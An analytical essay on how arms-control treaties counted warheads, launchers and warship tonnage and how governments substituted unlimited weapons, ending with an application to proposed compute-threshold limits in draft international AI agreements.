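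Attributing a fixed number of warheads to each launcher made some counts too high and others too low. The United States converted four Trident submarines to carry conventional cruise missiles but left their missile compartments in place. Each submarine still counted as 24 missiles with eight warheads apiece, so the official American total included 768 warheads that the submarines no longer carried. Bombers counted for less than they could carry. An American bomber equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads, though it could carry up to 20, and its Soviet counterpart counted as eight, though it could carry up to 16. A bomber with only bombs and short-range missiles counted as one warhead.

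### The Moscow Treaty: each side's own definition

The Moscow Treaty of 2002, by contrast, had no common counting rule. It limited each side to 1,700 to 2,200 strategic warheads, "as stated by" the two presidents in speeches the year before, according to the text in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*. The speeches gave no common definition of which warheads counted, so each government used its own.

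The American government explained in *The Moscow Treaty* (White House, 2002) that it would count warheads on missiles in their launchers, along with bombs and cruise missiles loaded on bombers or stored at bomber bases, except for a few spares. The Congressional Research Service reports that Russia counted no bomber weapons, because none were on its aircraft. A cruise missile stored at a bomber base would therefore have counted for the United States but not for Russia.

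President George W. Bush presented the 2002 Moscow Treaty's lack of detail as a virtue. He told the Senate that two countries that were no longer enemies did not need to regulate each other's every step, and the treaty had taken months to negotiate instead of years. It did not limit launchers, and the parties had to report their warhead totals only once, on December 31, 2012, the day the treaty was due to expire. New START replaced it before then.

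Even this loose definition influenced where the United States kept its weapons. Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists said in 2010 that the country had moved large numbers of bombs and cruise missiles from bomber bases to central storage over the previous five years. Each weapon it moved came off the American count, although the weapon still existed.

### New START: warheads actually on missiles

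New START, signed in 2010, restored detailed rules and for the first time combined them with a count of the warheads actually on each missile. A missile that could hold eight warheads but carried four counted as four. Each side declared its totals every six months, and the other could check a few missiles chosen at random.

The treaty had three ceilings: 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers whether deployed or not. A deployed missile is one in a working launcher, ready for use. A launcher is non-deployed if it is empty or used only for tests or training. The definitions worked out as follows:

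- A silo with a missile in it counted towards the 800, and its missile counted towards the 700.
- An empty silo counted only towards the 800.
- A missile in a depot counted towards neither, though its owner had to declare where it was.
- A warhead in a bunker did not count at all.

The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains the ceiling of 800 launchers and bombers as a guard against breakout. Spare missiles are little use without launchers, and a country with 700 deployed missiles and bombers could keep at most 100 launchers and bombers in reserve. The ceiling did much less to prevent upload, the addition of warheads to deployed missiles, because that needs no new launchers. Kristensen reported that the United States had many empty warhead slots on its missiles and had resisted any restriction on refilling them, while Russia's missiles were already close to full.

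### Taking a launcher off the count

A ceiling on launchers also needs a rule for when a launcher stops counting. START I required a party to dig out a silo to a depth of at least eight meters or blow it up to a depth of at least six. To remove submarine tubes from the count, it had to cut out the boat's whole missile section, or at least the tubes and the hull around them. These methods were expensive, so countries sometimes left unused launchers in the count instead. The United States kept 100 empty silos that still counted years after their missiles were removed.

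New START allowed cheaper ways to take launchers off the count. A party could fill a silo with gravel, or disable a submarine tube by removing its hatch and related equipment. The United States planned to reduce each missile submarine from 24 working tubes to 20 this way, without retiring any boats. It could also take all its B-1 bombers off the count once it had shown Russian inspectors that they could no longer carry nuclear weapons.

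A party could devise its own method for converting silos and bombers. It might have to demonstrate the result, but the other side had no right to reject the method. This flexibility later led to Russian complaints about American conversions, and in 2019 Russia's ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Antonov, said his government would not discuss extending the treaty until the United States dealt with them. Cheap conversion leaves the other side less sure that the owner can't reverse it.

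### Why the sublimits disappeared

START I set separate limits on heavy and mobile missiles because the United States considered those Soviet weapons especially destabilizing. One heavy missile could threaten several American silos, which might tempt the Soviet Union to strike first. Mobile missiles were hard to find, so the United States could not reliably target them in a war or be sure it had counted them all in peacetime.

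By 2010 both governments wanted to choose their own mix of land-based missiles, submarines and bombers. The Congressional Research Service says they also gave less weight to Cold War theories of stability. Russia had pressed to end the special limits on mobile missiles, which in practice affected only its own forces. American officials had come to accept that such missiles could make war less likely, because a country whose weapons can survive an attack has less reason to fire them early. Russia was also adding fewer than ten missiles a year, compared with dozens in the 1980s, so a hidden stockpile seemed less threatening.

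### One bomber, one warhead

New START counted each nuclear bomber as one warhead, however many weapons it could carry. The United States had 60 nuclear bombers in 2010, so they counted as 60 warheads. If each could carry 16 weapons, the fleet could deliver 960. An average of 16 is on the low side. *The “New START” Agreement* (Ford, 2010) uses 20 weapons for each of 44 B-52s and 16 for each of 16 B-2s, which gives 1,136.

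The negotiators needed the rule because neither country kept nuclear weapons on its bombers from day to day, so inspectors counting the weapons aboard would have found none. According to American officials whom Kristensen cites, the United States wanted to count the actual weapons at bomber bases, but Russia would not allow inspections of the storage bunkers.

Kristensen called the result a "fake" count and argued that it made the treaty's cuts look much larger than they were. The State Department's fact sheet *Central Warhead and Delivery Vehicle Limits of the New START Treaty* gives the new ceiling as 30 percent below the Moscow Treaty's. But Kristensen estimated that the 2,100 strategic warheads the United States then deployed would count as 1,650 under the new rule, and Russia's 2,600 as about 1,740. By his estimates, the United States was only 100 warheads above the new ceiling when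 the treaty was announced, and Russia only 190.

The rule also allowed the real total to rise. With 60 bombers, the United States could put 1,490 warheads on its missiles and still comply. If it then loaded the bombers with 960 weapons, it would have 2,450 warheads deployed, more than the 2,200 that the Moscow Treaty allowed under the American definition.

Ford, a former State Department official, objected to the 30 percent figure for another reason. The Moscow Treaty had set a range, and New START's limit of 1,550 warheads is only 8.8 percent below that range's lower end of 1,700. But he wasn't alarmed by the bomber rule and cared more about transparency than numbers. Kristensen also wanted both countries to ratify New START, mainly because it kept inspections going.

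Their arithmetic is right, and the official percentage compared two totals that the parties had reached in different ways. It is harder to judge whether the rule made anyone less safe. Bombers take hours to reach their targets and are poorly suited to a surprise attack. That is a fair reason to count fewer weapons than they can carry, but it doesn't explain why the count should be so low. Kristensen asked why the negotiators had not chosen ten per bomber, as in START I, or twelve, a typical load.

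### Visible units and meaningful units

The same two weapons come out very differently under the five agreements.

| | Silo with a three-warhead Minuteman III | B-52 equipped with 20 nuclear cruise missiles |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I | One launcher | Nothing |
| SALT II | One launcher, also counted as MIRVed | One bomber, also under the 1,320 ceiling |
| START I | One missile, plus the warheads listed for its type | One bomber and ten warheads |
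| Moscow Treaty (American definition) | Three warheads | Every weapon on board or stored at its base |
| New START | One missile and three warheads | One bomber and one warhead |

Units that are easy to observe tend to be poor measures of danger. Each government feared the warheads that could reach its territory, and a launcher count approximates their number only if every launcher carries about the same load. That stopped being true once missiles carried anywhere from one to ten warheads. Throw-weight was more informative, but measuring it required intercepting the radio signals a missile sent back during test flights, and the Soviet Union encrypted some of them.

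Warheads are a more direct measure of the danger than launchers, but counting them requires more intrusive checks. Lowenthal wrote in 1982 that to move from launchers to warheads, the United States and the Soviet Union would need either strict rules based on tests, or inspections inside each other's bases. He thought the Soviet Union would probably reject such inspections and the United States might too, and he doubted that occasional visits would be enough. New START later relied on ten such inspections a year, on the reasoning that a country could never be sure inspectors would not pick a missile carrying extra warheads.

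Attribution avoids some intrusive inspection by counting visible launchers and multiplying them by an agreed number of warheads per launcher. It works tolerably well as long as the agreed number stays close to the actual one. For AI, a data center is about as easy to photograph as a missile silo, but a photograph reveals little about the models running inside.

Even New START counted warheads only on missiles in their launchers, where inspectors could see them with limited access. A ceiling on all nuclear warheads, including those in storage, would measure each country's arsenal far better, but it would require access to storage bunkers, which Russia had refused even at its bomber bases.

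## Competition in the weapons that were not limited

Every counting rule leaves something out, as New START left out stored warheads. A government at its ceiling can still spend on whatever the rule omits, so critics of arms control argue that ceilings redirect military competition instead of reducing it. About a dozen cases from the naval and nuclear treaties test this argument.

### How a ceiling moves competition

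A navy at its ceiling must scrap an old battleship for every new one, so the money, shipyards and designers that would have enlarged its battle fleet become available for other work. A ceiling can also make other weapons more valuable. Once the naval powers had stopped building battleships, a large cruiser was the most powerful gun-armed ship most of them could add to their fleets.

How much this weakens a ceiling depends on two quantities. Suppose the ceiling saves a government an amount *S*. If the government spends a fraction *d* of that on other weapons, and each dollar spent on them buys a fraction *e* of the strength it would have bought before, then the strength it gives up is worth

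*S*(1 − *de*)

If half the savings go to substitutes that are 80 percent as useful per dollar as the limited weapons (*d* = 0.5, *e* = 0.8), the ceiling still removes 60 percent of the strength it would have removed if no one had bought substitutes. A government that chose its weapons sensibly would start with *e* below 1, since otherwise it would already have bought the substitutes. But *e* can rise as technology improves, and *d* depends on whether finance ministers let the armed forces keep the savings.

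A limit on the size of each weapon tends to become the standard size, because any ship smaller than the limit may meet a stronger one that is equally legal.

In the foreword to Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994), Ernest May describes a 1973 argument by the political scientist Hedley Bull. Bull thought limits on big-gun warships had stimulated work on aircraft carriers and submarines, and that an American-Soviet agreement covering only intercontinental nuclear weapons could have a similar effect. A cap on AI chips might likewise encourage work on getting more out of each chip.

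### The 10,000-ton cruiser

Cruisers were fast, medium-sized warships that scouted for the battle fleet and protected or attacked merchant ships. According to *Peace and Disarmament* (Fanning, 1994), they normally displaced between 6,000 and 7,500 tons. The Washington conference failed to limit their numbers because France insisted on 90,000 tons of submarines, and Britain therefore refused to limit the cruisers and destroyers it needed to fight them. A security guarantee might have changed France's mind, but the United States refused to give one. Hughes settled for a rule that no warship other than a capital ship or carrier could exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns larger than 8 inches.

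All five navies then built up to that limit. The table counts the 8-inch cruisers they laid down between 1922 and 1935.

| Navy | 8-inch cruisers | Of these, nominally about 10,000 tons |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 18 |
| Britain and Australia | 15 | 13 |
| Japan | 12 | 8 |
| France | 7 | 7 |
| Italy | 7 | 7 |
| Total | 59 | 53 |

Each navy used the others' plans to justify its own. In 1923 the British naval staff recommended seventeen 10,000-ton cruisers, while Japan had a programme of four. The US General Board asked for sixteen.

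Designers struggled to fit 8-inch guns, high speed and adequate armour into 10,000 tons. Fanning reports that the General Board compared the 8-inch gun, which fired a 250-pound shell, with the 6-inch gun, whose 100-pound shell could be loaded by hand and fired much faster. The Board chose the larger gun because it believed a ship should carry the heaviest armament possible for its size. In Britain, the 8-inch guns performed so poorly that in 1926 the Admiralty's controller suggested a smaller calibre for future cruisers, but neither navy wanted to have the weaker ships.

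*Treaty Cruisers*, a 1931 U.S. Naval Institute article, said the United States felt it needed these cruisers because they were "the biggest and most powerful ships allowed in their class" and because others had them. The article considered them too slow to catch the fastest light cruisers and too weak to face battleships. British opinion had also turned against them. *Hybrid Cruisers*, a newspaper report of the time, said the Daily Telegraph had called them a hybrid "born of political expediency" in March 1931 and had reported that Britain would build no more.

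The cruisers replaced only part of what the Washington treaty had stopped. The eighteen American cruisers, the last of which was not finished until 1939, totaled 180,000 tons. That was roughly a third of the tonnage the United States had been building in battleships and battlecruisers in 1921. There were six of each, all of more than 43,000 tons, for a total of about 520,000 tons by the older measure.

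Much of the money saved on battleships never reached the cruiser programmes. In the United States, a House subcommittee tried to cut the navy's fiscal 1923 budget by $100 million, counting partly on savings from scrapped ships. Congress authorized eight large cruisers in 1924 but at first paid for only two. In Britain, Chancellor of the Exchequer Winston Churchill clashed with naval leaders who wanted a costly build-up to balance Japan (Maurer 2012). Idle shipyards did create some pressure to build. When Prime Minister Stanley Baldwin announced new cruisers in 1923, he said they would help relieve unemployment and named hard-hit naval yards that might get the work. The next government cut the number from eight to five.

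### Japan's substitutes for battleships

Japan's naval planners wrote in their own papers that they wanted cruisers to make up for having fewer battleships. Sadao Asada, in a chapter of the Goldstein and Maurer collection, writes that they came to regard heavy cruisers as "semi-capital ships". In a war, Japanese cruisers and submarines were to attack the American fleet as it crossed the Pacific, so that Japan's smaller battle fleet would meet a weakened opponent.

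A Japanese staff study of 1929 credited 8-inch guns with twice the firepower of 6-inch ones. It also warned that long-range American cruisers could link bases from the Philippines to Hawaii and the Aleutians. Japan therefore wanted at least 70 percent of American strength in heavy cruisers. Its submarines would be hunting battleships rather than other submarines, so the number it needed did not depend on how many the Americans had. It decided to ask for 78,000 tons of them.

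France made a similar calculation. It had accepted the same battleship quota as Italy, but expected its cruisers and submarines to keep it ahead of the Italian navy and give it some leverage over Britain.

### Battlecruisers rebuilt as carriers

The Washington treaty may have hastened the rise of the aircraft carrier, which later replaced the battleship. The United States finished the battlecruisers Lexington and Saratoga as carriers, and Japan did the same with the battlecruiser Akagi and the battleship Kaga. By 1928 both navies had large, fast carriers that they probably would not have funded so soon if they had needed to build them from scratch. In an exercise in January 1929, Saratoga launched about 70 aircraft in a surprise mock attack on the Panama Canal.

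The treaty also gave the American navy a new reason to want carriers, because it barred the navy from fortifying its bases in the western Pacific. In 1925 the navy's chief, Admiral Edward Eberle, proposed to compensate with more carrier aviation, longer-range submarines, 10,000-ton cruisers and modernized battleships, according to a later U.S. Naval Institute history. The historian John Kuehn argues that the battleship freeze left the American navy stronger by 1941, and Pearlman (2010), reviewing Kuehn's *Agents of Innovation*, found his case convincing.

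But the treaty also limited carriers. After Lexington and Saratoga, officially 33,000 tons each, the United States had 69,000 tons of its carrier quota left. The navy designed its next carrier, Ranger, at 13,800 tons so that it could build five of them. Ranger proved too small, and the navy went back to larger ships. Older carriers took up most of Britain's quota. *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary of the 1922 Washington Naval Conference* (Costlow, 2022) quotes a study which found that hopes of further disarmament made it awkward for the Admiralty to request more carriers or aircraft.

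The conversions probably gave the United States and Japan several extra years of practice with large carriers. But carriers eventually overtook battleships because aircraft became able to carry heavier bombs and torpedoes over longer distances, and the treaty had little to do with that.

Japan also found a way to build carriers outside its quota, because the Washington treaty did not count carriers of 10,000 tons or less. In 1929 it began Ryujo, planned at about 8,000 tons. While Ryujo was still under construction, the London treaty of 1930 closed this gap by counting carriers of any size. Akagi and Kaga had already used 53,800 of Japan's 81,000 tons, by their official weights, and Ryujo had to fit into the rest. The navy added a second hangar to carry more aircraft, but this made the ship top-heavy, and it had to be rebuilt after completion.

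### Geneva, 1927

President Calvin Coolidge called a conference at Geneva in 1927 to limit the smaller warships. France and Italy declined to attend. The United States proposed 300,000 tons of cruisers each for itself and Britain and 180,000 for Japan, and wanted to build twenty-five 10,000-ton ships. Britain said it needed 70 cruisers to protect its trade routes, about 560,000 tons in all, and proposed smaller ships with lighter guns.

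These positions were very hard to reconcile. Within the American total, 70 British cruisers could have averaged only about 4,300 tons. Under the British total, an American navy that wanted equality would have had to build far more than it had planned. It had only ten modern cruisers, of about 7,000 tons each. It also had few bases in the Pacific, so its officers wanted ships large enough to carry the fuel to cross it.

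According to the U.S. Naval Institute history, none of the three leaders staked his prestige on success. The conference, an attempt to close the gap, broke up in August without a treaty. In 1929 Congress authorized fifteen more heavy cruisers, which brought the American programme to 23.

### The London quotas of 1930

The stock market crash of October 1929 made naval economies more attractive, and Britain lowered its requirement from 70 cruisers to about 50. The treaty signed in London the following April set separate quotas for each type of ship. The text, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, gives these totals for the end of 1936, in tons:

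| | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruisers with guns over 6.1 inches | 180,000 (18 ships) | 146,800 (15 ships) | 108,400 (12 ships) |
| Other cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 |
| Total | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 |

Japan's heavy cruiser quota equalled the tonnage of the twelve ships it had finished or was building, eight of 10,000 tons and four of 7,100. Its submarine quota was the same as the American and British quotas, but well below the 78,000 tons it wanted.

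To settle the Anglo-American cruiser dispute, the treaty let the United States give up any of its last three heavy cruisers for 15,166 tons of light ones. The negotiators had in effect agreed that a ton of heavy cruiser was worth about a ton and a half of light cruiser. If the United States gave up all three, it would have 339,000 tons of cruisers, the same as Britain.

The quotas cut programmes that governments had already announced. The First Lord of the Admiralty told Parliament that Britain would drop three planned 8-inch cruisers. According to *Treaty Results*, a May 1930 newspaper report, the United States had planned 23 but would complete no more than 15 before 1936, with an option on three more.

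But the new rules also gave navies new targets to build up to. The treaty limited destroyers to 1,850 tons each and allowed a navy to put only 16 percent of its destroyer tonnage into ships above 1,500 tons. For the United States, that came to 24,000 tons. It then built thirteen destroyers designed for 1,850 tons each, which filled the allowance almost exactly.

The treaty capped the number of heavy cruisers but only the total tonnage of light ones, so navies began building light cruisers as big as heavy ones. Japan's four Mogami-class ships each had fifteen 6.1-inch guns, and the United States responded with nine ships that each had fifteen 6-inch guns. The 1931 article on treaty cruisers had predicted that a ship with nine to twelve fast-firing 6-inch guns could beat an 8-inch cruiser at close range. After the treaties ended, Japan replaced the Mogamis' guns with 8-inch ones, which the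 ships had been designed to allow.

The treaty also exempted warships of 600 tons or less, whatever their armament. Japan designed torpedo boats just under that weight and gave them much of a destroyer's armament. One of them, Tomozuru, capsized in a storm in March 1934 because it was top-heavy.

Japan also built submarine tenders that it could later convert into carriers, and its navy developed long-range land-based bombers, which no naval treaty limited. In December 1941, such bombers sank the British capital ships Prince of Wales and Repulse.

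### More warheads on the same missiles

Under SALT I, which limited launchers but not warheads, the United States greatly increased the number of warheads it could deliver without adding a launcher. With one warhead on each missile, its 1,710 launchers would have held 1,710 warheads. By the late 1970s the same number of launchers held:

| American missiles | Launchers | Separately aimed warheads |
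|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III | 550 | 1,650 |
| Other land-based missiles | 504 | 504 |
| Poseidon (submarine) | 496 | 4,464–4,960 |
| Polaris (submarine) | 160 | 160 |
| Total | 1,710 | about 6,800–7,300 |

The Poseidon figure assumes nine or ten warheads per missile. (Polaris missiles could carry three, but all three fell on the same target, so they count as one in the table.) The American missile force could now attack about four times as many targets.

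The Soviet Union had no MIRVed missiles in service in 1972. By 1979 it had about 2,350 missile launchers, almost exactly as many as SALT I had allowed, and 752 of them were of MIRVed types. Each MIRVed missile carried at least four warheads on land and three at sea. At those minimum loads, the Soviet missile force carried about 4,500 warheads, nearly twice as many as it would have with one per missile.

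Henry Kissinger, who had led much of the SALT I diplomacy, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought more carefully about a world with MIRVs. The United States had been ahead in the technology and did not want to give up its lead. The lead lasted only a few years. American officials spent the late 1970s worrying about Soviet MIRVs, because the larger Soviet missiles could carry more and heavier warheads.

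### Cruise missiles and the SS-20

SALT I dealt only with ballistic missiles, so it also left out cruise missiles, which fly through the atmosphere like small unmanned aircraft. Within weeks of the signing, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked Congress for money to develop a long-range cruise missile for submarines. The United States put an air-launched type into service in 1982. SALT II had counted the bombers that carried such missiles toward its limits, but START I left sea-launched ones outside its ceilings. The United States and the Soviet Union instead promised separately to deploy no more than 880 each.

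The Soviet Union took advantage of the range threshold in SALT, which counted a land-based missile as intercontinental only if it could fly more than about 5,500 kilometres. In 1976 it began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads and a range of about 5,000 kilometres. The SS-20 could hit any target in Western Europe, and none of the SALT ceilings applied to it. The Soviet Union eventually had more than 400 SS-20 launchers. NATO responded by deploying new American missiles in Europe from 1983. Both sides gave up these weapons under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres.

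### Warheads in storage

A ceiling on deployed warheads also gives a government a reason to store warheads instead of dismantling them. The Federation of American Scientists estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 1,900 warheads in reserve, more than the 1,550 New START allowed it to deploy.

The easiest place to add warheads is the Minuteman III. The United States has 400 of these missiles in silos, each carrying one warhead but designed for three. Adding two more to each would put another 800 warheads on missiles, over half of New START's ceiling. TWZ's *What The Sunset Of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean For America’s Stockpile*, published when the treaty expired in February 2026, points out that at least some of the missiles would first need new platforms to hold the extra warheads. The Trident II missiles on submarines also have spare room. The navy could try to reopen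 the launch tubes it had disabled, and the air force could restore nuclear equipment to dozens of B-52s.

Keeping this reserve was legal under New START, but it affected how each side judged the other. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the treaty for the United States, warned senators in February 2026 that Russia might begin a rapid upload campaign. Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear Capability* (2026) reports that Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy in Geneva, said in July that the treaty had lapsed because Washington was ready to use its "breakaway" capability, by which he apparently meant upload. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, and the remark is best read as Russia's side of a dispute about blame.

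### Shorter-range and novel Russian weapons

New START left several gaps on purpose. When Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev opened the negotiations in 2009, they agreed to discuss only "strategic offensive arms", which, as the Congressional Research Service explains, excluded missile defences, shorter-range nuclear weapons and stored warheads. Ten years later, American officials told the Senate that Russia was expanding its shorter-range stockpile, which the Federation of American Scientists put at about 1,500 warheads in 2025.

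Russia has also developed weapons that fit none of the treaty's categories. In March 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented a nuclear-powered torpedo called Poseidon (unrelated to the American missile) and a nuclear-powered cruise missile called Burevestnik. Both are meant to carry nuclear warheads over intercontinental distances. He announced successful tests of both in October 2025.

Russian officials argued that New START did not cover some of their new systems because these were neither deployed missile launchers nor heavy bombers as the treaty defined them. They accepted that a new ten-warhead missile and the Avangard, a manoeuvring glide vehicle carried by a missile, would count, which suggests they were applying the definitions rather than ignoring them. The treaty let either side raise a new kind of strategic weapon in a joint commission, but it did not oblige the other side to accept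 a limit. Russia's ambassador in Washington said in 2019 that a new treaty covering these systems would also have to address American missile defences and long-range conventional weapons.

### Lawful substitution and cheating

Almost everything described so far, including the 10,000-ton cruisers, Ryujo, MIRVs, the SS-20 and stored warheads, complied with the ceilings in force. Some governments also cheated by understating their ships' tonnage, but a cruiser within the 10,000-ton limit was just as much a substitute for a battleship.

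Inspections can expose cheating, but they don't stop a party from switching to weapons the treaty doesn't limit. Preventing that takes a new rule, and the party that benefits from the gap has to agree to it. Even when negotiators succeeded, closing the gap took years. The London quotas on cruisers came eight years after the Washington treaty, and the INF Treaty came eleven years after the first SS-20s. START I, the first treaty to limit total warheads, came nineteen years after SALT I.

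Costlow argues that New START may have pushed Russia towards both shorter-range and intermediate-range weapons. No treaty limited the number of Russia's shorter-range warheads, but the INF Treaty banned the intermediate-range cruise missile, the 9M729, that the United States accused Russia of deploying. If the accusation was right, as NATO governments concluded, Russia was violating the INF Treaty rather than building a weapon that no treaty limited.

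Any replacement for New START will have to settle these categories again. In September 2026, the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks should have started "yesterday" and would take a long time (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

### Which weapons were already planned

A weapon can spread after a treaty without the treaty having caused it. The American navy wanted large cruisers before the Washington conference met, although Waters (2022), in *County Class ships of the Royal Navy*, calls the new wave of cruisers an unexpected and perverse consequence of the Washington limits. Fanning found that an admiral gave the General Board a plan for ten 10,000-ton cruisers in 1920, and that the Board recommended a similar programme the next year. American officers had admired Britain's Hawkins class, which displaced 9,750 tons and carried 7.5-inch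 guns. Hughes then took the Board's advice on where to set the limit, so for the United States at least, the limit was based on a design the navy already wanted.

The treaty probably increased the number of large cruisers and made them more alike, though it did not create the type. Congress had shown little interest in cruisers, and without the treaty the U.S. Navy would have had twelve huge capital ships to pay for first. The treaty ruled out those ships and gave all five navies the same cruiser limits to build up to.

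Japan's 1920 building plan already included 12 cruisers, 28 submarines and two aircraft carriers, as well as battleships. Britain had a carrier in service by 1918, and the United States was converting a coal ship into one before the conference. All three navies would have had carriers without the treaty, but probably not such large ones so early.

Better evidence comes from designs that make little sense without the treaty limits. No navy had an obvious military reason to want an 8,000-ton carrier, as Ryujo was meant to be, or to fit a destroyer's guns on a hull of less than 600 tons. Ranger's 13,800 tons came from dividing what was left of a quota by five. The treaties clearly shaped all three designs and made them worse.

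The nuclear record gives the substitution argument less support. The United States first tested MIRVs in 1968 and had them in service by 1970, two years before SALT I. It had developed them partly to overwhelm Soviet missile defences, but it kept deploying them after the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, signed the same day as SALT I, strictly limited those defences. SALT I failed to stop a programme already well under way. The submarine cruise missile is stronger evidence of substitution, because Laird requested it so soon after the signing, although the air-launched version grew out of an earlier decoy project. The SS-20 replaced Soviet missiles from the late 1950s that were due for retirement anyway.

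The timing also counts against Costlow's suggestion about intermediate-range missiles. American intelligence officials said Russia had probably begun developing the 9M729 by the mid-2000s and had started flight tests by the end of that decade. New START was not signed until April 2010.

Putin presented the torpedo and the nuclear-powered cruise missile in 2018 as a response to American missile defences, which the ABM Treaty had limited until the United States withdrew in 2002. New START did not cover either weapon, but if missile defence was the real motive, Russia built them because an earlier limit had ended.

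## What a limit on computing power would measure and miss

Most drafts of an AI agreement count computing power because big data centers, like the missile silos that American and Soviet negotiators began by counting, are hard to hide. Thousands of AI chips working together need a large building, heavy cooling equipment and a great deal of electricity. Only a handful of factories make advanced chips, so governments can count new chips where they are made. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places large computing clusters somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology fermenters, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Like a fermenter, a cluster can do permitted and forbidden work on the same equipment.

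A limit on what AI systems can do would address governments' fears more directly than a limit on computing power. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, write that they would have preferred such a limit, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, write that tests for dangerous abilities can miss dangers nobody has thought of. An inspector can, however, estimate how much computation a training run will use before it starts, while there is still time to stop it.

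The drafts measure training compute in FLOP (arithmetic operations) and the speed of a chip cluster in FLOP/s (operations per second). Counting chips would be simpler, but chips differ at least as much as battleships did. Drafters often convert them to multiples of the H100, an Nvidia chip that can do about 989 trillion operations a second. The "H100-equivalent" is therefore a common unit, as the standard ton was in 1922.

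Scher and colleagues also wrote a rule for counting operations at different levels of precision, because chips run faster when they use less precise numbers. Their draft counts either the actual number of operations or the equivalent number at 16-bit precision, whichever is higher, so a developer can't halve its count by switching to 8-bit arithmetic.

### The limits in the drafts

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, wrote a full draft treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. Their draft has four main numbers:

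- It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a trillion trillion operations.
- It requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.
- It bans further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP.
- It bars clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites.

The training limits determine how large an unmonitored cluster can be. A developer running 16 H100s at half their top speed for 8-bit arithmetic would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴.

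The ban starts slightly below what developers near the frontier were using in 2025. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and between 50 and 100 models had passed the proposed limit by mid-2025. The draft lets people keep using these models, many of which anyone can download, but restricts their further training much as the Washington treaty restricted refits. The treaty allowed 3,000 tons per ship for refits, whereas the draft's limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training applies to each run, and its definitions don't specify whether several runs on one model count together. Inspectors could still refuse any run above 10²² FLOP.

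Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals and found that four set numerical limits. Two are the drafts already mentioned. The others are *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre, both from 2025.

| Draft | Training ban above (FLOP) | License or monitoring for training above (FLOP) | Cluster ban above (FLOP/s) | License or monitoring for clusters above (FLOP/s) |
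|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 10²² | Not set | About 1.6 × 10¹⁶ (16 H100s) |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | Not set | Not set | Not set |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁹ | 10¹⁷ |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁰ | 10¹⁸ |

The limits in the training bans differ by a factor of a thousand. Even the two drafts that set the limit at 10²⁷ FLOP would work differently. The largest cluster that Miotti and colleagues allow equals about 10,000 H100s and would need more than three years at full speed to reach the training limit. Aguirre allows a cluster ten times as fast, which could reach it in less than four months.

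All these numbers apply to a single run or cluster, so they resemble the 35,000-ton limit on each battleship more than the tonnage quota for a whole navy. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. With all of them training at half speed, it could have finished a run of just under 10²⁴ FLOP about every ten minutes. The draft by Scher and colleagues comes closest to a total quota where it allows the United States and China to agree to limit how many AI chips the world makes each year.

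### How a fixed limit loosens

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Suppose training becomes *g* times as efficient each year. After *t* years, a fixed limit of *C* operations allows as much effective training as

*C* × *gᵗ*

operations would have given at the start. With a threefold yearly gain, that comes to 3⁵, or 243, times the original limit after five years. A developer could then stay within 10²⁴ FLOP and still produce a model that would have taken 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP when the treaty began.

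Scher and colleagues use a rate of threefold a year, and the newest survey of published rates, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), supports it. The survey cites a study of 231 language models in which the computation needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, a gain of about 2.7-fold a year. For running models rather than training them, it gives a gain of 3.2-fold a year after allowing for cheaper hardware, with a 90 percent interval from 1.5 to 6.8.

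Other estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of sixfold a year, with a range from no gain to fiftyfold. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho's best guess is tenfold, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. One calculation in MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* is higher still. The choice of rate matters a great deal because the gains compound.

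| Yearly gain in efficiency | Gain after five years | Limit as strict in year five as 10²⁴ FLOP was at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 32 | 3.1 × 10²² FLOP |
| Threefold | 243 | 4.1 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| Sixfold | 7,776 | 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP |
| Tenfold | 100,000 | 10¹⁹ FLOP |

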